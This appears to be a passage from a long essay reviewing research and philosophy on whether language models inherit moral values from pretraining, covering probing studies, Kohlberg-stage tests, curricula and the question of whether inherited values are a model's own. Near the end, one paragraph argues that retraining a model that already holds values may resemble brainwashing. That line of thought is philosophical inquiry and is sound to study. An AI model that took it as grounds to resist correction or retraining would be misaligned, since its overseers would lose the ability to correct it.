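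These patterns were already present in the base models, and post-training changed them. It increased the separation for care in the smaller Llama model by 0.35 and for sanctity in Mistral by 0.25, but reduced the separation for all five categories in the smallest Qwen model. Post-training also made Llama more consistent. In the base version of the smaller Llama, the moral posts scored lower than the comparison posts in a third of the layers, the reverse of what the direction should produce, and post-training cut that to 4%. Yu and colleagues did not find the pattern one would expect if developers put moral concepts into a model only in the last phase of training, which is little sign of them in the base models and much more afterwards.

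In 12 of the 14 models, fairness lay closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. A model that barely distinguishes loyalty from authority may have trouble when the two conflict, such as when an employee has to decide whether to report a friend.

The researchers also broke the broad directions down into narrower features with a second network, which represents each set of activations using only a few features from a very long list. Care split into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. The concepts reflect the people whose writing the models learned from. The base version of Llama, for example, had a feature that responded to passages on the religious and moral education of Christian children.

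In the steering test, the researchers added or subtracted one of the directions while each model filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 cases, the model's score on the matching concern rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, almost in proportion to the amount. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most about two percentage points in the models they checked, so the steering had not simply impaired the models overall. A direction running from authority towards care also shifted answers on a separate values questionnaire as psychologists would predict in about three quarters of cases. In 10 of 14 models, it did not shift stated politics as expected.

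Steering shows that the directions affect the model's answers and are not just by-products that only a probe can detect. But the test measured questionnaire ratings, which are very different from conduct. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check for wider side effects, such as changes in what a model refuses to do.

### The order in which moral distinctions appear

A finished model doesn't show when it learned a distinction. The Allen Institute for AI has published copies of its small model OLMo-2 1B saved throughout early pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 of these copies, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. Each step adjusts the model's connections after about two million tokens, so the copies cover about the first 76 billion of the 2.2 trillion tokens used to train the finished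 model.

The June study used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. The table shows the step at which the probes' accuracy in telling the two sentences apart, averaged over all 16 layers, first reached 70%, and what it was at the end of the series.

| Distinction | Example of a pair | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96% |
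| Sentiment | excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her brother | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | She handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading this as a miniature childhood in which a model first learns that betrayal is bad, then that motives matter. A crude classifier that only counts words, and has no access to the model, can also separate these pairs. Its accuracy is 86% on the morally loaded words, 80% on sentiment, 63% on the pairs that depend on several words and 59% on syntax, which is the same order as in the table. The first probe may therefore show only that words like "betrayed" soon become easy to tell from words like "greeted". The order of the last two rows is also uncertain, because the figure of 5,000 comes from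 averaging four ways of dividing up the sentences, two of which gave 4,000 and two 7,000.

The third set of pairs gives better evidence that the model learns something beyond vocabulary. It had four kinds of sentence, in which the moral difference lay in the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. In one pair, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner in one sentence and a guilty one in the other. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with them, so word cues from training were little help. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-counting classifier. In the early copies, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance to about 82% by step 9,000, when the model had read less than 1% of its training text, and then stayed there.

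These accuracies are much higher than those Yu and colleagues found, mostly because the task is easier. Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes on short, matched sentences much like the ones they had learned from, whereas Yu and colleagues took directions from invented scenarios and applied them to messy forum posts. Yu and colleagues' test is closer to how models are used.

### Declarations and stories

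Probe accuracy soon stops rising, so Reblitz-Richardson added a second measure, called fragility, which tests how much random noise must be added to the activations to make the probe fail. If a little noise is enough, the activations separate the probe's categories only narrowly.

To compare ways of teaching morality, Reblitz-Richardson took the copy of the model from step 1,000 and trained it further on each of three collections of text. One contained tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another repeated bare declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third, a control, contained Darwin's writing. Afterwards, probes could detect the moral distinction about equally well in all three cases, with peak accuracies of 74 to 75%, but training on the declarations left the most fragile representations.

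The model trained on declarations had smaller activations overall, so the same amount of noise disturbed it more. Correcting for this shrank the gap between stories and declarations to about a third of its original size. The remaining gap was 0.44 on the corrected scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

Darwin's writing also left more robust representations than the declarations did, so a lack of moral stories doesn't explain why the declarations did worse. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised "X is wrong" as a surface pattern, and the sharp fall in its loss on the declarations supports this. The result fits the finding by Baines and colleagues that worked cases teach a rule better than general descriptions of people obeying it. Varied, concrete writing seems to be a better source of moral concepts than a list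 of moral declarations, although one small model is weak evidence.

### How moral concepts settle into place

A model could represent morality as a single signal for anything moral, or as a set of unrelated categories. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) tested these possibilities by training a separate probe for each moral foundation, this time including liberty as a sixth, and measuring the cosine between the probes' directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

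The average cosine between pairs of moral directions in the finished model was 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson built six comparison probes in the same way for things like verb tense and topic, and these averaged 0.013. So the model represents the moral foundations as distinct but related, and not every set of probes would show this relation.

This arrangement forms early. The average cosine was 0.06 at step 0, when the model's connections were still random, and rose to 0.31 by step 2,000 and 0.34 by step 5,000. It then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations became slightly more distinct. Accuracy was still climbing steeply when the arrangement formed, so the model apparently learned roughly how moral categories relate before it could identify each of them reliably.

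Moral foundations theory divides its six foundations into three that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and three that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division, but the test could hardly have detected it, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, and even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance. When an algorithm grouped the activations without being given the categories, its groups had almost no relation to the foundations. A probe can therefore recover the psychologists' categories from the model's activations, even though the model doesn't mainly sort moral text by them.

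Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of pain. Each dilemma's direction overlapped with the directions for its own two foundations about 2.7 times as much as with those for unrelated pairs, and it usually overlapped with both about equally. This suggests that the model represents both values without ranking one above the other. However, the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction. The rest may reflect the conflict itself or just the dilemmas' narrative style, which differed from the plain sentences used for the foundation probes.

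### Verdicts without new labels

Recognising what a case is about is easier than judging it. If pretraining also teaches moral judgment, we should be able to get good verdicts from a base model without telling it which verdicts are good. Simply asking does not work well. Alizadeh and colleagues asked base models whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did barely better than chance, and post-trained chatbots did clearly better than the base models they came from.

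The researchers then used a method that Wen and colleagues had introduced, Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for the set of verdicts that hang together best by the model's own lights, using this score:

score = Σᵢ log P(verdict i | claim i, all other claims with their verdicts) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can easily predict each verdict from the others. The penalty applies when two verdicts can't both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The search starts with a few random verdicts. It repeatedly proposes a verdict for a new claim or revises an old one, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set. No person marks the verdicts right or wrong at any point.

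All four base models' verdicts were right at least 81% of the time on the Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowd workers. They were more accurate than the chatbots' verdicts, even when the researchers gave the chatbots many worked examples. On ETHICS, a test divided by moral theory, the gains were uneven. Accuracy on commonsense cases rose from 65% to 86% in the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% in Mistral. It also rose a great deal on questions about duty and justice. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, the smaller Llama improved only from 52% to 60%. This may be partly because people often write about whether somebody behaved badly but seldom compare pleasant experiences.

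Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the models on 8,094 statements that applied human rights to particular groups, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Base models gave the wrong answer about 12% of the time and chatbots about 10%, but the coherent verdicts were wrong only 4% of the time. All the models did better when the statement said that people *should* have the right. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned human aspirations against bias. But some of the errors may not have been moral errors, since the answer that a persecuted group lacks a right may describe the world accurately.

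*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why coherence should lead to the right answers, based on description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. The most coherent set of verdicts is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe to somebody who already has the pretrained model. So the method recovers whichever way of sorting the claims pretraining has made simplest to describe, and for everyday moral claims this is evidently close to what people call right and wrong.

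Wen and colleagues showed the limits of this method with an invented preference. They paired poems, counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better, and told the model only to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining connects the sun with quality. Since the method did succeed with moral claims, the model must already have had a prominent way of sorting them by moral criteria.

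But the method doesn't show that a model can work out morality independently of people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the whole procedure, including pretraining, as "semi-supervised", and the pretraining corpus contains a great many moral verdicts written by people. ETHICS takes some of its cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and threads from that forum may well have been in the training data. The answers ETHICS counts as correct are also just the judgments of crowd workers. If the same search were applied to talkie, a model trained on no text from after 1930, it would presumably produce a coherent set of verdicts that reflect the moral views of 1930.

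### Knowing betrayal without minding it

The evidence supports the second premise fairly well. Models trained only to predict text come to represent moral categories early and without moral instruction. The third premise needs more evidence because, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, a probe finds where moral information is readable, not whether the model uses it when it writes. In some preliminary tests in the August study, removing a foundation's direction changed what the model wrote about that foundation, but the tests did not compare this with removing a random direction. The study also does not establish whether the component that the foundations share is moral at all. It may represent emotional charge instead, since stories of cruelty and betrayal are upsetting.

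Even if both doubts were settled in the models' favour, a model could use a genuinely moral concept of betrayal in everything it writes and still have no preference for loyalty. In steering experiments by Yu and colleagues, adding a direction raised a model's stated concern for others, and subtracting the same direction lowered it. Because the same concept can shift a model either way, finding it doesn't show that the model is committed to caring about others, or how much concern it will show when it acts.

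## Whether skipping the stages of development matters

A model can have the concept of betrayal without minding betrayal, and one explanation is that it never grew up. That explanation combines two separate doubts. Suppose a drug gave a fifteen-year-old the moral outlook of a thoughtful fifty-year-old overnight. Her doctor might doubt that any drug could do this, because people reach such an outlook only by living through the years before it. This doubt is about how mature values develop, and experiments can help resolve it. Her mother might accept that the drug works and still feel that the outlook isn't really her daughter's, because the girl did nothing to arrive at it. Her doubt is about what makes a value someone's own, a question that philosophers have debated for decades and that no experiment will settle.

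### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Judging by what they say, language models do not reason like small children. They should if every mind has to pass through Kohlberg's stages in order, since they have passed through none of them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, published in March 2026, tested 13 post-trained models on six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, and a broken promise. Each model answered directly, then after reasoning step by step, then in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses. The table compares the result with the study's rough figures for people.

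| Kohlberg's stage | Models' responses | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | 0% | about 5% |
| 2. Exchange | 1% | about 10% |
| 3. Good relations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4. Social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5. Social contract | 55% | about 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' responses and about 20% of people's. Model size made little difference. The lowest average stage was 5.00, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the highest was 6.00, for a Qwen model about seven times as large. But a model with 8 billion averaged 5.17. When models played a moral philosopher, the average rose from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

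The models' choices mostly matched their justifications, but some models' choices fell short of them. This gap was largest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length.

The researchers call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism". They think the people and reward models that rate answers during post-training rate them higher when they mention dignity, rights and universal principles, so models learn to answer any dilemma in that style. Models then acquire the language of mature morality without the development that leads people to it.

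### How far the ventriloquism reading holds up

Part of the case for this reading is circular. The researchers expected a system with genuine moral reasoning to improve with size and come to resemble the human distribution, in which stage 4 dominates. But a large model isn't a small model grown older, and nobody suspects a judge of insincerity for reasoning about the law better than most adults do. The question is whether a mind can reach stage 5 without going through stage 4, so the lack of a stage 4 period can't by itself show that the stage 5 talk is hollow.

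The claim that models reason almost identically across dilemmas is also weaker than it looks. It relies on an intraclass correlation above 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to the study's appendix, the calculation treats the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters, so a high value means that a model which scores above the others on one dilemma tends to do so on the rest. The value would stay just as high if every model dropped two stages on the same dilemma. The narrow range of averages is better evidence, but stages are so broad that an argument about property and an argument about promises can both count as stage 5. Kohlberg also expected people to reason at much the same stage whatever the dilemma, so he might have taken this consistency as a good sign.

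No person checked the scoring. The three judges, versions of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, gave similar average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. But all three had been through the kind of post-training that supposedly produces the lofty language, so they may all overrate it. The researchers acknowledge this, as well as a possible circularity, since the definitions of Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what post-training rewards.

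The study's biggest gap for the inheritance argument is that it included no base model, so it doesn't test whether the stage 5 talk comes from the corpus or from post-training. If a base model already reasons this way when it continues a thoughtful writer's work, models inherited it from the corpus. As a partial substitute, the researchers point to a Qwen model trained for programming, which presumably had less moral training. They report that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stages than its general-purpose counterparts. Yet they list its average stage as 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen model closest to it in size, and the type of training had no significant effect on stage across the 13 models. Alizadeh and colleagues found that base models can yield good moral verdicts, which also suggests that post-training isn't the only source of moral competence, although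 good verdicts don't show that a model can justify them well.

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, used a questionnaire instead of AI judges. Psychologists developed the questionnaire in the 1970s from Kohlberg's theory. The respondent reads a dilemma and ranks the four most important of twelve considerations. A consideration from stage 5 or 6 adds 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth, so someone who ranks such considerations first and third scores 60. Average adults score between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63. GPT-4 scored 55.7. GPT-3 scored 29.8, slightly below the 30.6 expected from random choices, but its score is weak evidence about its morals. It couldn't follow the full instructions, and when given simpler ones, it often picked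 the first, third, fifth and seventh considerations regardless of their content.

These models are now very old, and their results varied much more between dilemmas than those of 2026 models. On two of the nine dilemmas, no model beat random choice. GPT-4 did poorly on a new dilemma about a teacher in India who can rent a house among strict vegetarians only by hiding that he eats meat. The comparison with graduate students is still useful, because the model that did best in 2023 scored like highly educated people, who also write a disproportionate share of the considered moral argument in a corpus. Kohlberg's interviews recorded what people say on the spot, whereas much of the text a model learns from has been revised. Some of the gap between 86% and 20% may therefore reflect the difference between writing and speech.

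Kohlberg's scheme measures only what a subject says, and better scoring would not change that. The models' choices in the dilemmas add little, because the same choice can rest on very different reasons. Heinz could steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife or because he thinks life matters more than property. Studies that give models tasks and compare their behavior with the values they profess test more directly whether those values extend beyond what they say. The dilemmas do show that a system can produce mature moral arguments without going through the stages. If the stages are necessary, they must be necessary for something other than producing those arguments.

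### Raising a model

If development does matter, a developer could try to give a model something like it. This is the idea behind "model raising", which Aydin and colleagues proposed in November 2025. They would rewrite the training corpus in five ways.

- Everything reaches the model through a single narrator. A novel no longer just begins, because the text first says "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*".
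- Facts come with experience attached. The narrator reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data and notices how one lie led to others.
- The narrator takes part in conversations as a pupil, a friend or a member of a family. A grandfather who explains forestry also conveys that one should look after a forest. These are scripts for the model to predict, since it can't hold a conversation before it has learned the language.
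- Material runs from simple to complex. Definitions of honesty come early, then historical cases of corruption and their consequences, then dilemmas in medicine, journalism and law.
- The text reflects the chosen values from the first token onward.

Aydin and colleagues expect that a model trained this way would have more difficulty using its skills against its values, because it would have learned both through the same narrator. They admit that a developer would have to choose a set of values before training starts, and would lose the neutral base model that companies now adapt to many products. Drechsler and Plump argue that the ethical model behind such a system should be configurable instead of universal, which would be difficult if the values were present throughout the training corpus.

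The language model that rewrites the corpus would get its own values from post-training, which Aydin and colleagues compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They reply that such a model behaves well enough when nobody is attacking it, so it can safely teach a student model whose values will go deeper.

Only the fourth change resembles a sequence of stages. Researchers have begun to test the others, which concern who is speaking and how soon the values appear.

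### Whether values have to come early

Three of the five people who proposed model raising also worked on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). Its researchers took about 10% of the documents in a corpus, half of them harmful and half harmless, and had a language model add a short first-person comment to each, judging the preceding text by a written list of principles. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the last stage. Both then went through identical post-training.

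The researchers tested the models on two-option dilemmas about how an AI should behave, which the training had not targeted. The model trained with the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that received them late. Late comments were no better on this test than no comments. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, so it may grow with scale. Comments in the third person did little to help the smaller model follow the principles, which supports the proposal's emphasis on a narrator who says "I".

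Models trained on the comments late were at least as good as those trained on them early at refusing harmful requests when users tried to trick them. An early start also made little difference in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. In their base models, late documents about well-behaved AIs changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout training. The results may differ because the documents used by Tice and colleagues mostly described AIs from the outside, whereas the comments were written in a voice the model could continue as its own. The two experiments also used different dilemmas. Finding out would require an experiment with both kinds of text.

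Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested something closer to a sheltered childhood. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text that an AI judge had rated safe, and added two other kinds of text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. One was harmful text rewritten to explain what was wrong with it, and the other was examples of somebody refusing harmful requests. Until these were added, the models were trained only on the safe text.

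In ordinary use, the base models whose shelter ended after 20% or 60% of training resisted harmful requests best, and the model sheltered throughout training did worst. This fits the common view that children need some protection at first but should eventually hear about cruelty from somebody who can explain it. However, a different method of producing text, which discards continuations the model flags as harmful, worked best when the explanations began immediately. Starting immediately also made harmful and harmless text easiest to tell apart in the model's internal activity. The models that started sooner were also trained on more explanatory text, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of timing from that of amount. It also measured refusals, which are a small part of mature values.

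### Whether the order of the text matters

None of these experiments arranged the corpus from easy to hard. Many others have done so, a method called curriculum learning, but they tested whether it improved language skills, not values.

*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) reports the most direct test of a childlike training order. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model, on about 29 million words of recorded conversation between children and the adults around them. On a grammar test designed for this kind of language, the model scored 75.6% when the conversations were in order of the child's age, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. The childlike order scored lowest, but the differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. Invented conversations with children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15 gave much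 the same result. The recordings are a limited test of growing up, since about 90% involve children between two and five.

Other ways of ranking text by difficulty have done little better. The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a systematic comparison of orderings in the first round found few improvements. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the challenge since its start in 2023 and found no consistent benefit from sorting text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. In one exception, an entrant in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) raised an average score for language understanding from 59.7 to 61.0 by starting with short sequences and moving on to longer ones.

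An order based on the model itself seems to work better. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes ranking examples by how strongly they influence a model's predictions. This order beat random order by as much as 12 percentage points in one type of model and almost 5 in another. But the paper suggests that the method may work because of the mechanics of training, not because it resembles how children learn.

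Larger experiments suggest that the order of training text affects the speed of learning more than the result. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With a good measure of difficulty, models that read easy text first matched the performance of models trained on randomly ordered text in 18 to 45% fewer steps. When the text was strictly sorted from easy to hard, most of that lead was gone by the end of training. Some of it lasted when the easy-to-hard phase was only a warm-up before shuffled text, with gains of up to 3.5%. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models went through the same sequence of learning phases regardless of text order, and that order affected the stability of training less in larger models.

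These results give little support to the idea that a scaffolded corpus would produce better values, but they don't refute it, because nobody has yet sorted a corpus by moral difficulty and measured the effect on values. Piaget and Kohlberg also thought that a child advances when her present way of thinking stops working, not because adults feed her lessons in the right order. A boy who thinks fairness means trading favours gets stuck when a friend who can't repay him needs help, and he has to find a better idea. A model that reads about this problem after simpler stories has not been stuck. Reblitz-Richardson found that moral distinctions become readable inside a model in a certain order, but this doesn't show that the model went through stages, since the order may mostly reflect how easy the words are to tell apart. So even if ordered text fails to help, the doctor in the example could still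 be right that the stages are necessary, because no model has been through them.

### Agents who begin as adults

The mother's doubt remains even if the drug works perfectly. Philosophers have examined it by imagining people who acquire an adult mind all at once. Most were asking when someone is morally responsible for an action, but their answers depend largely on whether the values behind the action are the person's own.

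In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of it. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word in a setting that would give it a meaning. He concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, and it follows that Swampman has no values either, however kindly he behaves.

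Many philosophers find it hard to accept Davidson's claim that Swampman has no thoughts, since Swampman could apparently argue that he does. Even if Davidson was right, a language model differs from Swampman because its use of the word "promise" is no coincidence. It comes, through training, from millions of people who made promises and wrote about them. That probably wouldn't have satisfied Davidson, who thought that words get their meaning when speakers respond to each other and to things they can both perceive. He later argued that typed conversation alone can't show whether a computer means anything. On this view, inherited values are a problem because the model has had too little contact with the things its words are about. Childhood matters because that is when people normally make this contact, but it might be possible to make it later.

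Harry Frankfurt thought that history doesn't matter at all. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he observed that people have desires about their own desires. One addict hates his craving for a drug, while another is content with it. Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it, as the contented addict does. He later added that it makes no difference how she came to identify with it. He argued that if a manipulator gives somebody an entirely new character, that person is responsible for acting on it, because all of us owe our characters to circumstances we did not control. On this view, the fifteen-year-old would own her new outlook as soon as she woke up and endorsed it.

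Frankfurt's view is the most favorable to the inheritance argument, but it still requires something in the model to do the endorsing. A base model can continue the diary of a man who is ashamed of his cruelty and, a moment later, the diary of one who is proud of it. Each character identifies with some desires and rejects others, but it is hard to say that the model does either. One of these characters would have to become the model's own settled point of view. It would not matter whether that happened at the first token or in the last week of training, so the proposal to raise a model around a single "I" could be right that the model needs one even if training doesn't have to start with it.

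In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses a case to argue that Frankfurt is wrong about whether the history of a person's values matters. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because, over the years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more articles, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and implant her values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on her devotion and fully endorses it. By Frankfurt's standard, Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's is. Mele disagrees, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change what she cares about, and left her with values she can't get rid of.

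The case separates the question of whether a person's values are her own from the question of how she behaves. Ann and Beth now work equally hard, so a dean who only counts articles has no reason to care which of them developed her values herself. A company that only wants reliable behaviour from a model could take the same attitude. But someone who wanted to praise Beth for her dedication, or ask her what she wants for her own sake, would have to consider how she came to have her values.

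Mele's objection does not automatically apply to someone who never had any other values. He also discussed instant agents, who come into existence as adults with a full set of beliefs and values. Such an agent had no earlier commitments for anyone to override. Mele's requirement therefore rules out certain histories, such as Beth's, but doesn't demand a particular one, such as a childhood. He allows that an instant agent might be responsible for what it does.

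For a language model, much depends on whether it already had values for post-training to override. If a base model is a mixture of characters with no commitments of its own, post-training looks more like creating an agent than brainwashing one, and adjusting the model's connections without its consent would be no worse than giving a baby a temperament. But if pretraining has already given the model values, retraining it to hold different ones resembles what the dean did to Beth. Model raising could therefore make matters worse, because the more successfully developers gave a model deep values of its own from the start, the stronger the objection would be to changing them later.

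Michael McKenna's "Responsibility and Globally Manipulated Agents" (2004) challenged the distinction between Beth and the instant agent. It compared Suzie Normal, who has lived an ordinary life, with Suzie Instant, whom a god creates as an adult exactly like her, down to apparent memories of growing up. McKenna argued that someone who thinks Suzie Normal acts freely and responsibly has good reason to say the same of Suzie Instant, since they have the same abilities and weigh the same reasons in the same way. But a god could also create an exact copy of Beth as she is after the brainwashing. If the copy is responsible for her work, it is hard to explain why Beth isn't. Mele can answer that Beth has lost something the copy never had. McKenna's opponents consider this loss decisive, while a follower of Frankfurt would say it shows that Beth has been wronged, but not that her present values aren't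 hers. McKenna later accepted a modest version of the view that history matters.

Suzie Instant has an advantage over an assistant because she believes that she had a childhood. When she wonders why she cares about honesty, she can falsely recall being caught in a lie at seven. An assistant that knows it is an AI has no such story about itself, although it has read thousands of other people's. If part of owning a value is being able to say where it came from, the assistant would have to give the unusual answer that it learned honesty from strangers' writing.

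John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more history than Mele does. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of making decisions that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, a person must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and hold this view of herself because of her evidence for it. Fischer and Ravizza included the last condition to exclude anyone in whom a scientist has electronically induced a sense of responsibility.

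Children usually meet these conditions with help. Parents treat a girl as responsible before she quite is, and she gradually finds that she is, as she sees her brother cry when she hits him and look pleased when she apologises. Suzie Instant seems to remember doing such things but has not yet done any. On this view, she isn't responsible for her first act, though she might become responsible once she has seen what her choices do and how people respond.

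The same would hold for a language model. During pretraining it only predicts text, so it can't have evidence about the effects of its own choices. An assistant that says it takes responsibility for its mistakes may say so only because post-training rewarded it for saying so, which is close to the case of the scientist with the electrodes. But Fischer and Ravizza's conditions don't specify a childhood or any particular length of time. A model that acted, found out what had happened to the people affected, and revised its view of itself in response would have begun to meet them.

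## How a learned concept becomes the model's own conduct

A model makes no choices during pretraining, so it has no conduct. An assistant has conduct because it chooses between answers and people act on what it tells them. A defender of the third premise, the step from modelling values to having them, therefore has to explain how a model that predicts text comes to have conduct of its own.

To produce text, a program picks the next piece at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 after a customer's complaint, about six in ten replies will begin with "Sorry", with no separate step for deciding whether to apologise.

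### From an observed word to a produced word

Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and disputed Viteri's argument, has since made this mechanism central to his explanation of why current models behave well. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the letter "a" comes next in the corpus, training raises the probability the model assigns to "a" in that context. The model generates text from these same probabilities, so as it learns to predict what people write, it also learns to write that way.

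People have no such shortcut. A listener predicts sounds, but to speak she has to send commands to her tongue and lips, and there is no straightforward way to translate one into the other. Byrnes holds that people imitate each other because they want to, whether or not they notice. A teenager who sees someone skateboarding is more likely to take it up if she admires that person and less likely if she despises them.

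Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. Someone watching learns that Ahmed wants something, that joining the queue is possible, and that people who join it get ice cream after a few minutes. These facts give the watcher no reason to join unless she already likes ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in and follow the rules of the queue, but Byrnes thinks this comes from inborn social drives. A person without those drives could understand Ahmed perfectly without caring about him, just as a hunter can understand a deer.

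Imitation helps the inheritance argument a good deal, because a model that imitates can act on what it knows about kindness without a drive to be kind. A person who knows what kind people do still needs a motive to do it. Psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy, in a case Byrnes mentions, apparently taught them to fake it better. Once a model can predict what a kind friend would write after bad news, it can write that itself.

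Byrnes had used the same fact as an objection in replying to Viteri, with the example of a system that says "I'm hungry" whatever its own state. Both uses are sound, but they support different conclusions. A model can behave kindly without having acquired a motive for kindness, so its kind behaviour is poor evidence that it has one.

Byrnes thinks this reassurance applies only to systems that learn mainly by imitation. He expects future AI to work more like a brain, choosing actions because of past rewards. For such a system, other people's kindness would be just another fact about the world, which it could know without becoming kind itself. Even current models don't always generalise as a person would, and much of what they imitate is fiction or raw data.

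### How much of the conduct comes from pretraining

Byrnes puts the share of a current model's competent behaviour that comes from imitation at 99%. To explain the figure, he gives some partly invented probabilities that a model will produce a correct answer when asked for a difficult proof. One can convert each improvement into bits, the unit used earlier for the loss, with the formula

bits gained = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

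| Stage of training | Probability of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

By this count, pretraining supplies about 156 of 164 bits, or 95%. The share depends heavily on the length of the answer. An untrained model would have about a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ chance of producing a proof ten times as long, and if the other figures stayed the same, pretraining's share would be over 99%.

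The count is a much weaker measure of values than of skill. Suppose a customer points out a mistake, and the assistant can reply with an admission or an excuse of the same length. Each reply starts with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and pretraining raises both to 1%. Post-training then raises the admission to 30% and cuts the excuse to 0.01%. Pretraining has supplied 97% of the bits behind the admission, but none of the preference for it over the excuse. Almost all of those bits went into writing English that fits the customer's message, which both replies do.

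This does not refute Byrnes's own conclusion, because he claims only that post-training favours some learned patterns over others and seldom builds new ones. He adds that post-training changes a model's connections much less than pretraining does. Training on ratings uses far less computation than pretraining and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's predictions. Training on checkable problems uses more computation than training on ratings, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts. He warns that this may no longer hold if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning.

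### The assistant as a character

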